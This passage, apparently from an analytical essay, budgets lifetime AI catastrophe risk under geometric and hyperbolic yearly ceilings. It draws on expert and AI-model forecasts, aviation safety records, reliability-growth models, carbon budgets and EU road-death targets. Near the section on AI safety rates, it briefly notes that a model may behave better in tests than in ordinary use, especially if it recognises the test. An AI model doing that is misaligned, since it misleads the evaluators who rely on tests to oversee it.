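| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 1% total used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 2050 |
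| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 2039 |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 2030 |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 2032 |
| Geometric schedule | 0.34% | 0.92% | 1.00% | never |
| Hyperbolic schedule | 0.31% | 0.73% | 0.89% | never |

None of the forecasts stays within a 1% total. Even in the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the forecast risk by 2050 slightly exceeds what either schedule allows. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the forecast risk uses up the whole lifetime total by the end of that year. The two schedules' running totals never differ by more than 0.19 percentage points, while the experts' overall forecast for 2050 exceeds both by more than one percentage point.

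The risk in the AI models' forecasts also rises before it falls. It is only 0.01% for the first twelve months, a tenth of the first ceiling. Their other figures imply about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.14% for the rest of the century. On this forecast, the ceiling would be easy to meet in the first year, but the risk would be far above it within a few years.

The four models behind the median disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). That fivefold spread is larger than the ratio between the two schedules' ceilings in any of the first 50 years. A regulator relying on forecasts like these could not tell which of the two schedules actual risk was following.

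Forecasters may also be too optimistic about risk because they tend to underestimate how fast AI progresses. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have done so every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. Some experts dispute that there is a systematic error. If there is, the rapid scenario deserves more weight, and in the survey it carries five times the risk of the slow scenario by 2050 and about twelve times by 2030.

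The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of the surveyed forecasters expected lower risk because they thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before any event could kill a tenth of humanity. Forecasts like theirs already assume some regulation. They depend on how people will respond to the risk as well as on the technology, so a government that enforced a falling ceiling could make them wrong.

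Individual researchers often give much higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Harford is sceptical of such figures and suggests that people make up a number because all the considerations are too hard to keep in mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Spread over 30 years, that is about 1% a year, or ten times the first ceiling.

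One of the highest recent estimates, a 50% chance of AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, comes from Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reported it on November 28. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* that the estimate covers both the destruction and the disempowerment of humanity, so it is closer than the survey to measuring the catastrophe that the ceilings are meant to limit. The estimate also assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown" of frontier AI development, but a society that enforced either schedule would probably have to impose one. Without a slowdown, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 amounts to about 16% a year, which would use up the 1% lifetime total in about three weeks.

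## The yearly reduction each schedule demands

Under either schedule, a society must reduce the risk of AI catastrophe every year, indefinitely. No record of AI catastrophe risk exists to compare the required cuts with, but airlines and engineers have recorded how fast they reduced other kinds of failure. The aviation records cover about half a century.

### Shrinking cuts and lengthening halving times

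In the worked example, every geometric ceiling is 10% lower than the one before. The hyperbolic ceiling is 9%/((*n* + 8)(*n* + 9)) in year *n* and 9%/((*n* + 9)(*n* + 10)) in the year after. The later ceiling is therefore (*n* + 8)/(*n* + 10) times the earlier one, so the cut after year *n* is

2/(*n* + 10)

| After year | Geometric cut | Hyperbolic cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 13.3% |
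| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8% |

The cut after year 10 is the same in both schedules because both start with ten years of cover. On a smooth power-law curve, the allowed risk falls at a proportional rate of *p*/(*t* + *τ*) a year, where *τ* = (*p* − 1)*B*/*r*₀. This equals the exponential curve's rate, *r*₀/*B*, when *t* = *B*/*r*₀, which is the initial years of cover. With ten years of cover, a power-law curve therefore falls at a faster rate than the exponential one for the first ten years and at a slower rate afterwards, whatever its exponent.

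The power-law curve with exponent *p* initially falls *p*/(*p* − 1) times as fast as the exponential curve, which is twice as fast when *p* is 2 and three times as fast when *p* is 1.5.

The geometric ceiling halves every 6.6 years. The hyperbolic ceiling first halves after about 3.9 years, and the next three halvings take about 5.6, 7.9 and 11.1 years. Each halving takes about √2 times as long as the one before, because the ceiling is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the sum of elapsed time and a constant. Ten halvings, which reduce a ceiling about a thousandfold, take 66 years on the geometric schedule and 294 on the hyperbolic one.

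### Half a century of safer flying

Commercial aviation has one of the longest records of steady safety improvement. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* covers research by Arnold Barnett, an MIT air safety expert, and Jan Reig Torra, who found that deaths per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Barnett puts the decline at about 7% a year, or a halving every decade, and credits technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of safety agencies.

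Between neighbouring periods, the risk per boarding fell by about 5% to 10% a year, and the rate was about the same at the end as at the beginning. Aviation has therefore followed a roughly geometric path, though with a slower decline than in the worked example. The table shows how many times lower the risk per boarding has become since the middle of the first period, and how far each ceiling falls in the same time.

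| Years from start | Aviation risk per boarding | Geometric ceiling | Hyperbolic ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 times lower | 2.9 times lower | 4.2 times lower |
| 20 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 24 | 17 |
| 40 | 23 | 68 | 27 |
| 47.5 | 39 | 149 | 36 |

Aviation is behind the geometric schedule at every date in the table, and by the end the geometric ceiling has fallen almost four times as far. Aviation is behind the hyperbolic schedule for 40 years and overtakes it only near the end. Catching up late doesn't undo the extra risk from the early decades, which still counts toward the lifetime total. If AI risk started at 0.1% a year and fell by 7% a year, the total over all time would be 1.43%. If 7% were the fastest achievable decline, risk would have to start at 0.07% a year to keep the total within 1%.

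Aviation also looks better when risk is measured per boarding than when it is measured per year. The ceilings limit total yearly risk, however much people use AI, so total crashes or deaths are the closer comparison. Learmount (2026), in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, counts 2,230 deaths in 41 fatal airline accidents in 1985, the worst year on record, and 420 deaths in 11 accidents in 2025. Deaths therefore fell by about 4% a year and fatal accidents by about 3%, even though the comparison starts from the worst year. Airlines now carry about four times as many passengers as in 1980, and this growth offset much of the improvement per boarding.

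AI use could grow much faster than air travel did. If it grew by 20% a year, the risk per use would have to fall by 25% a year for the total yearly risk to fall by 10% a year.

More recent aviation data suggest slower progress. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, an improvement of about 5% a year. Accidents of all kinds averaged 1.31 per million flights over the last ten years and 1.27 over the last five, according to IATA. Learmount describes yearly fatal accidents and deaths as fairly constant over the past decade, at around their lowest level ever. Barnett, by contrast, sees no sign yet of a level of risk that airlines cannot get below.

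A single year's data show almost nothing about the trend. IATA's measure of fatality risk almost tripled between 2024 and 2025, mainly because of a small number of crashes. If nearly 40 million flights a year are too few to show whether airline safety improved by 7%, a regulator could not confirm a 10% cut in AI risk by counting catastrophes. It would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests and minor incidents.

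Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes. Nobody could do that after a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, so AI developers would have to learn from indirect evidence. Aviation is also one of the great successes of safety engineering, so reducing risk faster than aviation did is probably ambitious for a new industry.

### Failure rates that fall too slowly

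Engineers who develop complex equipment test it until something fails, find the cause, change the design and test again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes how repeating this cycle makes a system more reliable in steps. The standard model of this improvement is a power law, known as the Duane model or, in its statistical form, the Crow-AMSAA model.

In this model the failure rate after *t* hours of testing is *αt*^(−*β*), where *α* is a constant and *β* measures the speed of improvement. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives typical values of *β* between 0.3 and 0.6, and NIST's *NHPP power law* puts *β* between 0 and 1 in general. For any *β* in that range, the expected number of failures by time *t* is proportional to *t*^(1 − *β*), which grows without limit even if engineers keep improving the equipment.

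This kind of improvement follows a power law, but its exponent is below 1, so it meets neither risk schedule. If AI risk started at 0.1% in the first year and fell in proportion to *n*^(−*β*), the cumulative risk would reach the 1% total in year 18 with a *β* of 0.3, in year 33 with 0.5 and in year 50 with 0.6. Progress also becomes very slow, since halving the failure rate takes four times as much total testing if *β* is 0.5, and ten times as much if it is 0.3.

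A worked example in the handbook shows how imprecisely a test may measure the current failure rate. A system failed ten times in 1,500 hours. The first three failures came within 43 hours and the last two after 1,299 and 1,478 hours, so the system was clearly improving, and NIST estimates a *β* of 0.52. By the end, the average time between failures was about 310 hours, but the 80% confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours, which is too wide to detect a 10% change in the failure rate.

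Other engineers doubt that improvement continues even at this pace. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, a NASA paper, argues that it more often stops partway through a test. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones examines 14 sets of failure times, most from military handbooks. Ten showed improvement, but in nine of those the failure rate fell briefly at the start and then stayed roughly constant. In the other four sets, the final failure rate was two to five times the initial rate.

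The two NASA papers analyse the same 56 failures and get very different exponents. A Duane curve fitted to all the data falls with an exponent of 0.28. Jones first subtracts a constant failure rate and then finds an exponent of 0.96, but this doesn't mean the equipment kept improving that fast. Jones measures the cumulative rate, the number of failures so far divided by the elapsed time. Once the early faults are gone, their contribution to this average falls as 1/*t* because the same few failures are spread over more hours.

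A failure rate that levels off uses up a lifetime total faster than one that keeps falling slowly. In the ten data sets that showed improvement, the final failure rate averaged 17% of the initial one. If AI risk fell from 0.1% to 0.017% a year and stayed there, the constant part alone would use up the 1% total in 59 years. The 17% is rough because Jones calculates the initial rate from the time of the first failure, which depends heavily on chance. Test programmes also end, whereas airlines and regulators have kept working on safety for generations.

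### What a finite total assumes about faults

Software engineers use several models of how a program's failure rate falls as they find and fix its faults. The models make different assumptions about the faults, which determine whether the total number of failures is finite.

| Model | Assumption | Decline of the failure rate | Failures over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | A finite number of faults, all equally easy to find | Exponential | Finite |
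| Littlewood | A finite number of faults, some much harder to find than others | Power law with an exponent above 1 | Finite |
| Musa–Okumoto | Each failure leads to a repair that lowers the failure rate by the same percentage | Proportional to 1/(*t* + constant) | Unlimited |

In the Littlewood model, programmers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and the percentage improvement per year shrinks. If the failure rates of individual faults follow an exponential distribution, with many rare faults and few frequent ones, the overall failure rate falls as a power law with an exponent of exactly 2, which is the hyperbolic schedule. The geometric schedule corresponds to the less realistic case in which every fault is equally easy to find.

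In the Musa–Okumoto model, each failure leads to a repair that lowers the failure rate by a fixed percentage, say 5%. Repairs become rarer as failures do, so the failure rate declines harmonically in calendar time and the total number of failures has no limit. A regulator that tightened its rules by a fixed percentage after each AI incident would face the same problem, because its progress would slow as incidents became rarer.

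The Goel–Okumoto and Littlewood models assume a finite number of faults, which is doubtful for AI risk. They describe a program that gains no new faults while programmers repair the old ones, but AI developers keep releasing new systems, and each may bring dangers that its predecessors lacked. The models also assume that programmers find a fault when it causes a failure. If a fault would cause a catastrophe, developers have to find it some other way.

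### When experience grows exponentially

The Duane model measures progress against hours of testing, while the schedules are set in calendar years. If engineers do more testing every year, a decline that is slow per hour can be fast per year. Suppose the failure rate falls in proportion to *E*^(−*β*), where *E* is the total amount of testing so far, and *E* grows by a constant percentage *g* each year. The failure rate is then multiplied by (1 + *g*)^(−*β*) every year. This factor is constant, so a power law in total testing becomes a geometric decline in calendar time.

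With a *β* of 0.5, total testing has to grow by 23% a year to produce the 10% yearly cut in the worked example. It has to grow by 19% if *β* is 0.6 and by 42% if it is 0.3. AI developers might sustain such rates for some time, since they can run tests automatically and in parallel. But with a *β* of 0.5, total testing after 50 years would have to be 38,000 times its starting level under the geometric schedule and about 1,500 times under the hyperbolic schedule.

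Lifetime total risk can be finite without exponential growth in testing, which must end eventually. If total testing grows in proportion to *t*^*k*, the failure rate falls in proportion to *t*^(−*kβ*), and the lifetime total is finite if *kβ* is greater than 1. With a *β* of 0.5, total testing must grow faster than the square of time, so a constant amount of testing each year would not be enough.

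This works only if engineers can gain the experience without running the risk. Suppose they gain it by deploying AI systems, and deployment grows by 23% a year while the risk per use falls by 10%. The total risk would then rise by about 11% a year. Total risk rises for any *β* below 1, because use then grows faster than the risk per use falls. Airlines avoided this because their risk per boarding fell faster than their traffic grew. AI developers would need to do much of their learning in tests where a failure cannot cause a catastrophe.

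### Can humanity keep reducing risk?

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives two reasons why continued reduction may be easier than it looks. First, some measures have lasting effects, such as research into the risks, institutions that prevent them, and a more prudent and patient culture, so constant effort could keep lowering the risk. Second, the number of new risks may be limited, particularly if technology eventually reaches a ceiling.

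The limited stock of risks in Ord's argument plays the same role as the finite number of faults in the Littlewood model. If the stock is limited, people can work through it and the lifetime total can be finite. Even a treaty that permanently halves AI risk provides only one halving, and the geometric schedule requires a second halving 6.6 years later. Society would have to keep adding new measures as effective as the old ones.

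Ord also describes a much slower decline. His numerical example cuts existential risk by a tenth per century, while the geometric schedule cuts AI risk by a tenth per year. The hyperbolic schedule takes about 1,900 years to slow to Ord's pace. Even if his reasons for optimism are sound, they may not support either schedule in its first decades.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that risk will fall very far. The "time of perils" view holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad examines three arguments for expecting this drop and finds all of them weak.

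One argument is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that its supporters say little about why this should happen or how much it would reduce risk. Greater unity, for example, would make governments consider everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to them. Even if risk fell twentyfold as a result, which Thorstad doesn't suggest, that would cover only about 28 years of the geometric schedule and 33 of the hyperbolic one. Greater patience has limits too, since voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

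Another argument, from economics, is that people should spend more on safety as they become richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk therefore rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for an end to the time of perils, but he points out that the model treats consumption as the source of risk. People who worry about AI and engineered diseases mostly blame technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it.

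Thorstad also doubts that countries would spend as much on safety as the model assumes, because each would pay the full cost of its own precautions while the whole world shared the benefit. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop the economic argument further for risks from technology. They find that faster technological development can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Their result has exceptions, including sufficiently extreme policy failures.

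The last argument is that settling other planets would make humanity harder to destroy. Thorstad replies that this mainly protects against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Ord puts natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks.

Thorstad's case is weaker for AI than for existential risk in general, because he leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. He is also arguing against the prediction that risk will fall, whereas a ceiling is a decision to make it fall. But governments that adopted a ceiling would have the same reasons to leave the burden of reducing risk to others. That burden could be much heavier on the geometric schedule, which requires a 38,000-fold reduction over the first hundred years,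 compared with 133-fold on the hyperbolic schedule.

### Assumed rates of progress in AI safety

Nobody has measured how fast the risk of AI catastrophe can fall, so researchers who model it have to assume a rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when launching an AI far more capable than humans would be best for people alive today. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, while people continue to die of disease and old age. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a launch would cause a catastrophe falls by a constant percentage for each year of waiting. The paper tries rates from zero to 99% a year and describes 1% as "very slow", 10% as "moderate" and 50% as "brisk".

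A more detailed version lets the rate change over time. Before the technology exists, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year, since researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they can examine the real system, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for a year. The rate returns to 5% or 10% a year for five years as researchers run out of easier problems, and is 2% a year after that.

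This pattern of fast early progress and diminishing returns resembles the hyperbolic schedule. In the 6.3 years before the final slowdown, risk falls by 60% or 69%, depending on which rate applies in the five-year phase. In their first 6.3 years, the hyperbolic ceiling falls by 64% and the geometric ceiling by 49%. But the slowdown to 2% a year comes much too early for either schedule. Even the hyperbolic one requires yearly cuts of more than 2% until year 90. If yearly AI risk started at 0.1% and followed Bostrom's pattern from the moment the real system existed, the years after the slowdown alone would add 1.5% or 2% to the lifetime total.

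Bostrom's rates apply to a single launch, not to a risk that recurs every year, and he warns readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers". *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also uses a decline of 10% a year, but only as an illustration. The fact that several sources use 10% is therefore no evidence that it is achievable.

A fall in the rate at which AI models misbehave in tests does not show that the risk of catastrophe has fallen by the same proportion. If a new model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios and its predecessor did so in 30%, the rate has fallen by 90% in one step, a reduction that takes 22 years on the geometric schedule. But the rate measures how often a model breaks a rule in scenarios that its testers chose, and most such failures would do little harm. A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use, particularly if it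 recognises the test. And if the new model is more capable or has many more users, the yearly risk of catastrophe could rise even though the misbehaviour rate has fallen.

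## What a missed year costs

The ceilings in the worked example add up to the whole lifetime total of 1%, which leaves no room for a missed year. If a planned cut doesn't happen and risk stays at the previous year's ceiling, the excess uses up some of the risk allotted to later years. If a regulator responded by delaying the whole schedule by a year, the lifetime total would exceed 1%. To keep to the total, the regulator could instead lower every later ceiling by the same percentage or make the rest of the decline steeper.

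### Delaying the whole schedule

If risk stays at 0.1% in year 2 and the regulator delays every later ceiling by a year, society accepts the 0.1% ceiling twice and every other ceiling once, so the lifetime total becomes 1.1% on either schedule. A one-year delay always raises the total by the repeated ceiling. Repeating the ceiling for year 50 adds only 0.0006 percentage points on the geometric schedule and 0.0026 on the hyperbolic one.

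Occasional delays add little to the lifetime total. If society kept every tenth ceiling for a second year, the total would rise to about 1.06% on either schedule. If it kept every ceiling for two years instead of one, the total would double to 2%.

The schedules differ much more if progress keeps slowing down. Suppose the first ceiling lasts one year, the next two years, the one after that three, and so on. The geometric schedule then adds up to 10%, which is far over budget. The hyperbolic schedule's total is infinite, because its ceilings fall roughly in proportion to 1/*n*² and counting each one *n* times turns them into a harmonic series.

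Delay also weakens the commitment. If a regulator can move the schedule back whenever it misses a year, the lifetime total depends on how many times it does so, which the schedule does not limit.

### Lowering every later ceiling

A regulator that keeps to the calendar has to offset the excess risk by lowering later ceilings. On the geometric schedule, the ceiling for year 2 is 0.09%. If risk stays at 0.1% that year, 0.80% is left for later years instead of 0.81%, so every later ceiling has to be 1.2% lower than planned. The reduction is the same whenever the miss occurs, because the rest of a geometric schedule is a scaled-down copy of the whole.

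On the hyperbolic schedule, a miss after year *m* lowers every later ceiling by

2/((*m* + 8)(*m* + 9))

The table compares both responses. The delay columns give the increase in the lifetime total in percentage points, and the last two columns show how much lower than planned the later ceilings must be to keep the total at 1%.

| Miss after year | Delay, geometric | Delay, hyperbolic | Lower ceilings, geometric | Lower ceilings, hyperbolic |
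|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.049 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 | 1.2% | 0.06% |

Missing a cut in the first few years adds more risk on the hyperbolic schedule than on the geometric one, because the early hyperbolic cuts are larger. From year 5 on, a miss adds less risk on the hyperbolic schedule.

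Recovery is harder than these percentages suggest. Ceilings 1.2% below the plan are a small sacrifice in the long run, but society also has to get back to the planned path in a single year. After a miss in year 2, the geometric ceiling for year 3 is 0.08%, so risk has to fall by 20%. The hyperbolic ceiling is 0.067%, so risk has to fall by a third. On both schedules, the cut in the year after a single miss is exactly twice the cut originally planned for that year.

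A society that has just failed to cut risk by 10% may well fail to cut it by 20%. On the geometric schedule, the required cut would then rise to 30%, and to 40% after a third miss.

### A steeper decline

The regulator can avoid this sudden drop by spreading the recovery over all later years. At the end of any year, the geometric schedule in the worked example has nine times that year's ceiling left to spend. Each missed year uses up one of the nine. If the original yearly cut is *c*, the cut needed after *k* missed years in a row is

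*c*/(1 − *kc*)

| Missed years in a row | Yearly cut needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 9 | Budget exhausted |

The first missed year adds about one percentage point to the yearly cut, but the eighth adds almost 17. After nine missed years, the budget is used up and the ceiling has to be zero. Schedules with faster cuts allow fewer missed years. With a planned cut of 20% a year, four missed years exhaust the budget. If the ceiling is meant to halve every year, one missed year exhausts it, because the remaining budget equals the last year's ceiling.

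Partial misses add up too. If risk started at 0.1% and fell by 7% a year, roughly the long-run rate at which aviation risk per boarding has fallen, the required cut would rise to 16.5% a year after ten years. If the 7% decline continued, the budget would run out in year 17, even though risk had fallen every year.

A regulator can also spread the recovery on the hyperbolic schedule, by fitting a new hyperbolic curve to the remaining budget and the last ceiling. Each yearly cut is then the size the original plan set for two years earlier. One year of that delay comes from the lack of progress, and the other from the budget spent during the missed year. After a miss in year 2, the next cut is 20% instead of 16.7%. After a miss in year 51, it is 3.4% instead of 3.3%. The extra effort shrinks as the years pass, whereas on the geometric schedule the yearly cut stays at 11.1%.

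### Years of cover as a safety margin

If a scheduled cut is missed, that year's risk exceeds its ceiling by the size of the cut. How much this matters depends on the years of cover, which is the remaining budget divided by the coming year's ceiling. The geometric schedule always has ten years of cover, while the hyperbolic one has *n* + 10 after *n* years. After year 50 on the hyperbolic schedule, the next cut is only 3.3% of the current ceiling, and the coming year's ceiling is only a sixtieth of the remaining budget. On the geometric schedule, the cut is still 10% and the ceiling is still a tenth of the remaining budget.

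Cover also determines how far risk in a single year can exceed its ceiling before it exhausts the remaining budget. Under the geometric schedule, a year with ten times the permitted risk exhausts the budget whenever it happens. The hyperbolic schedule has 20 years of cover in year 11, so exhausting its budget that year would take twenty times the permitted risk. In year 51, it would take sixty times.

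In absolute terms, both schedules become more fragile as their budgets shrink, but the geometric one does so much sooner. If a new type of AI system pushed risk back up to 0.1% for one year, the geometric budget could absorb the increase up to year 22 and the hyperbolic budget up to year 81. If it happened in year 51, the hyperbolic schedule would still have 0.05% left afterward, while the geometric schedule would have had only 0.005% left beforehand.

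The hyperbolic schedule can absorb more missed years because it allows less risk in years 2 to 24, but a society gains this protection only after making the steep early cuts. After year 1, nine missed years in a row exhaust the budget on either schedule. After year 10, it takes nine on the geometric schedule and 18 on the hyperbolic one.

### Discovering that past risk was higher

All these calculations assume that the regulator knows how much risk society has run. But the regulator might believe that it met every ceiling and learn years later that its estimates were too low, in which case the extra risk still counts against the budget.

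If the true risk is always twice the estimate, the full 1% is used up once the estimates add up to 0.5%. That happens in year 7 on the geometric schedule and at the end of year 9 on the hyperbolic one. The table shows when it happens for other errors.

| True risk compared with the estimate | Geometric budget gone | Hyperbolic budget gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Year 23 | Year 90 |
| 1.5 times | Year 11 | Year 18 |
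| 2 times | Year 7 | Year 9 |
| 3 times | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| 5 times | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 10 times | Year 1 | Year 1 |

The hyperbolic schedule gives the regulator decades longer to discover a small error, but the choice of schedule hardly matters for a large one. The leading AI models' forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 differ by a factor of five, and an underestimate of that size would exhaust the budget in the third year under either schedule.

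Even if some budget remains after the correction, it is smaller than the regulator thought, and current risk is higher. Suppose the regulator learns after five years that risk was always double the estimate. On the geometric schedule, society has used 0.82% instead of 0.41%, and current risk is 0.131% a year. The remaining 0.18% would last less than a year and a half at that level, so staying within the budget would require a steady decline of 42% a year. On the hyperbolic schedule, 0.29% is left and current risk is 0.099% a year, so a steady decline of 26% a year would be enough.

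Estimates can also turn out too high, in which case society has taken less risk than it thought and can raise later ceilings. But a regulator that loosens the schedule after downward corrections and doesn't tighten it after upward ones will exceed the lifetime total. Upward corrections may also be more common, because developers have a motive to produce low estimates.

A small revision to a carbon budget can matter a lot once most of the budget has been used. Raupach and Davis work with an all-time quota of 3,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and also consider a lower estimate of 3,000 billion tonnes. The lower quota is 14% smaller, but past emissions had already used more than half of the quota, so the amount left for future fossil-fuel emissions falls by over a third. The required rate of decline rises from 5.5% to 7.9% a year.

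Asking for more certainty has a similar effect. Raupach and colleagues calculate that for all greenhouse gases together, raising the chance of staying below 2°C from 50% to 80% reduces the cover from 37 years to nine, which they call "impossible". The worked example for AI starts with ten years of cover. Emissions may be harder to cut quickly than AI risk, because they come from power stations and vehicles that last for decades, but ten years is still short by the standards of climate policy.

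### When the decline cannot start at once

The geometric schedule assumes that risk starts falling at its full rate immediately. Emissions can't do that. Energy companies need time to build cleaner power plants, and people need time to change how they use energy. Instead of an immediate decline at a rate of 1/*T*, where *T* is the years of cover, Raupach and Davis therefore use a curve that bends downward gradually:

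*f*(*t*) = *f*₀[1 + (*r* + *m*)*t*]*e*^(−*mt*)

Here *f*₀ is the current level of emissions, *r* is their growth rate when the effort begins, and *m* is the rate of decline they eventually approach. Emissions at first keep rising at the rate *r*, then fall once the exponential term dominates.

The area under the curve is *f*₀(2*m* + *r*)/*m*², and it has to equal the quota, which is *f*₀*T*. Solving for *m* gives

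*m* = (1 + √(1 + *rT*))/*T*

If emissions are flat at the start, *r* is zero and *m* is 2/*T*, so the eventual rate of decline is twice what it would need to be if the decline began immediately. If emissions are growing at the start, the rate is higher still.

If AI risk followed the same curve and its lifetime total equaled ten years at the starting risk, it would eventually have to fall at a continuous rate of 20% a year, instead of the 10% needed if the decline started at full speed. After five years, risk would be 26% lower, compared with 39% for the full-speed decline. Holding risk steady for five years and then starting an exponential decline would also require a 20% rate.

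Risk from AI may also be rising when the schedule begins. If it is growing by 20% a year, the formula gives an eventual decline of 27% a year. Risk would keep rising for about a year and a half, peaking 13% above its starting level, and would exceed the first ceiling of 0.1% throughout that time. A regulator that adopted either worked schedule without allowing for this growth would miss its targets from the start.

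Raupach and Davis find that global emissions would eventually have to fall by 5.5% a year for an even chance of staying below 2°C. Starting ten years later would raise this to more than 9%. They also compare these rates with the fastest declines in the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed. The required rate is close to the middle of that range with no delay, but near the top after a delay of only five years.

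Real economies have rarely achieved even the lower of these rates. Raupach and colleagues point to Sweden and France, whose emissions fell by 4% to 5% a year in the early 1980s, and to the collapse of the Soviet Union, when emissions fell by around 7%. Each decline lasted only a few years, and the Soviet one came with widespread hardship. None resulted from deliberate climate policy. They call delay a "buy now, pay later" approach to the carbon budget.

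Their curves for the same emissions quota but different starting dates all pass through roughly the same point, about 35 years after the earliest start if the quota provides 50 years of cover. Before this "pivot time", delay allows higher emissions, and afterwards it requires lower ones. Steeper geometric schedules for AI risk have the same property. Whether society misses one year or eight in a row after year 1, the recovery schedule allows more risk than the original up to year 10 and less from year 11 on. Officials who fall behind therefore get looser limits for almost a decade, while their successors face the tighter ones.

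Past decisions can also use up part of a budget in advance. Raupach and Davis estimate that existing power plants, vehicles and other equipment would emit about half of the remaining 2°C quota if people used them for their normal lifetimes. Models whose weights are already public could be an equivalent in AI, since developers can't recall them. If those models accounted for half of the lifetime total, all future systems together would have to stay within 0.5%.

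All these rates assume that later cuts make up for the delay. If they don't, the total rises, and by more if risk is growing. Suppose AI risk starts at 0.1% and grows by 20% a year until a decline of 10% a year begins. Starting at once gives a total of 1%. Waiting one year gives 1.3%, because society incurs 0.1% during the wait and begins the decline from 0.12% instead of 0.1%. Waiting five years gives 3.2%. Likewise, if later carbon cuts are no faster, each year of growing emissions raises the peak temperature.

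### Three targets for halving road deaths

The European Union has set three targets for halving road deaths, for 2001–2010, 2011–2020 and the decade to 2030, according to *What does EU road safety policy look like?* by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. Halving a risk in ten years requires cuts of 6.7% a year, which is a slower decline than the geometric schedule in the worked example.

| Period | Target | Change in road deaths |
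|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | −50% | −43% |
| 2010–2020 | −50% | −36% |
| 2019–2030 | −50% | −15% by 2025 |

The 2020 result makes the underlying decline in EU road deaths look faster than it was. European Data Journalism Network's *EU has world’s safest roads, recorded fewest traffic-related deaths in 2020* (2021) reports that deaths fell by 17% that year, to 18,800, as the pandemic kept people off the roads. By 2019, deaths had fallen by only about 22% over the decade. They then rose by 5% in 2021, according to the European Commission's *Road safety in the EU* (2022).

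The EU is also far behind on its current target of halving road deaths between 2019 and 2030. Deaths in 2024 were only 12% below the 2019 level, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026). The report gives the necessary reduction as 4.6% a year. That is roughly right if it means 4.6% of the 2019 figure each year, but a compound cut of 4.6% a year would reduce deaths by only 40% by 2030. Halving them would take a compound cut of 6.1% a year.

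The European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) gives a final figure of 19,350 deaths, about 3% fewer than in 2024. Because the drop was so small, the yearly cut the EU needed to reach its target rose from 8.9% at the end of 2024 to 10% a year later. The European Road Safety Charter's *Europe is moving at two speeds on road safety* (2026) describes a report in which the European Transport Safety Council, a nonprofit, gives the same 10% and calculates that deaths should have fallen by 31% by 2025.

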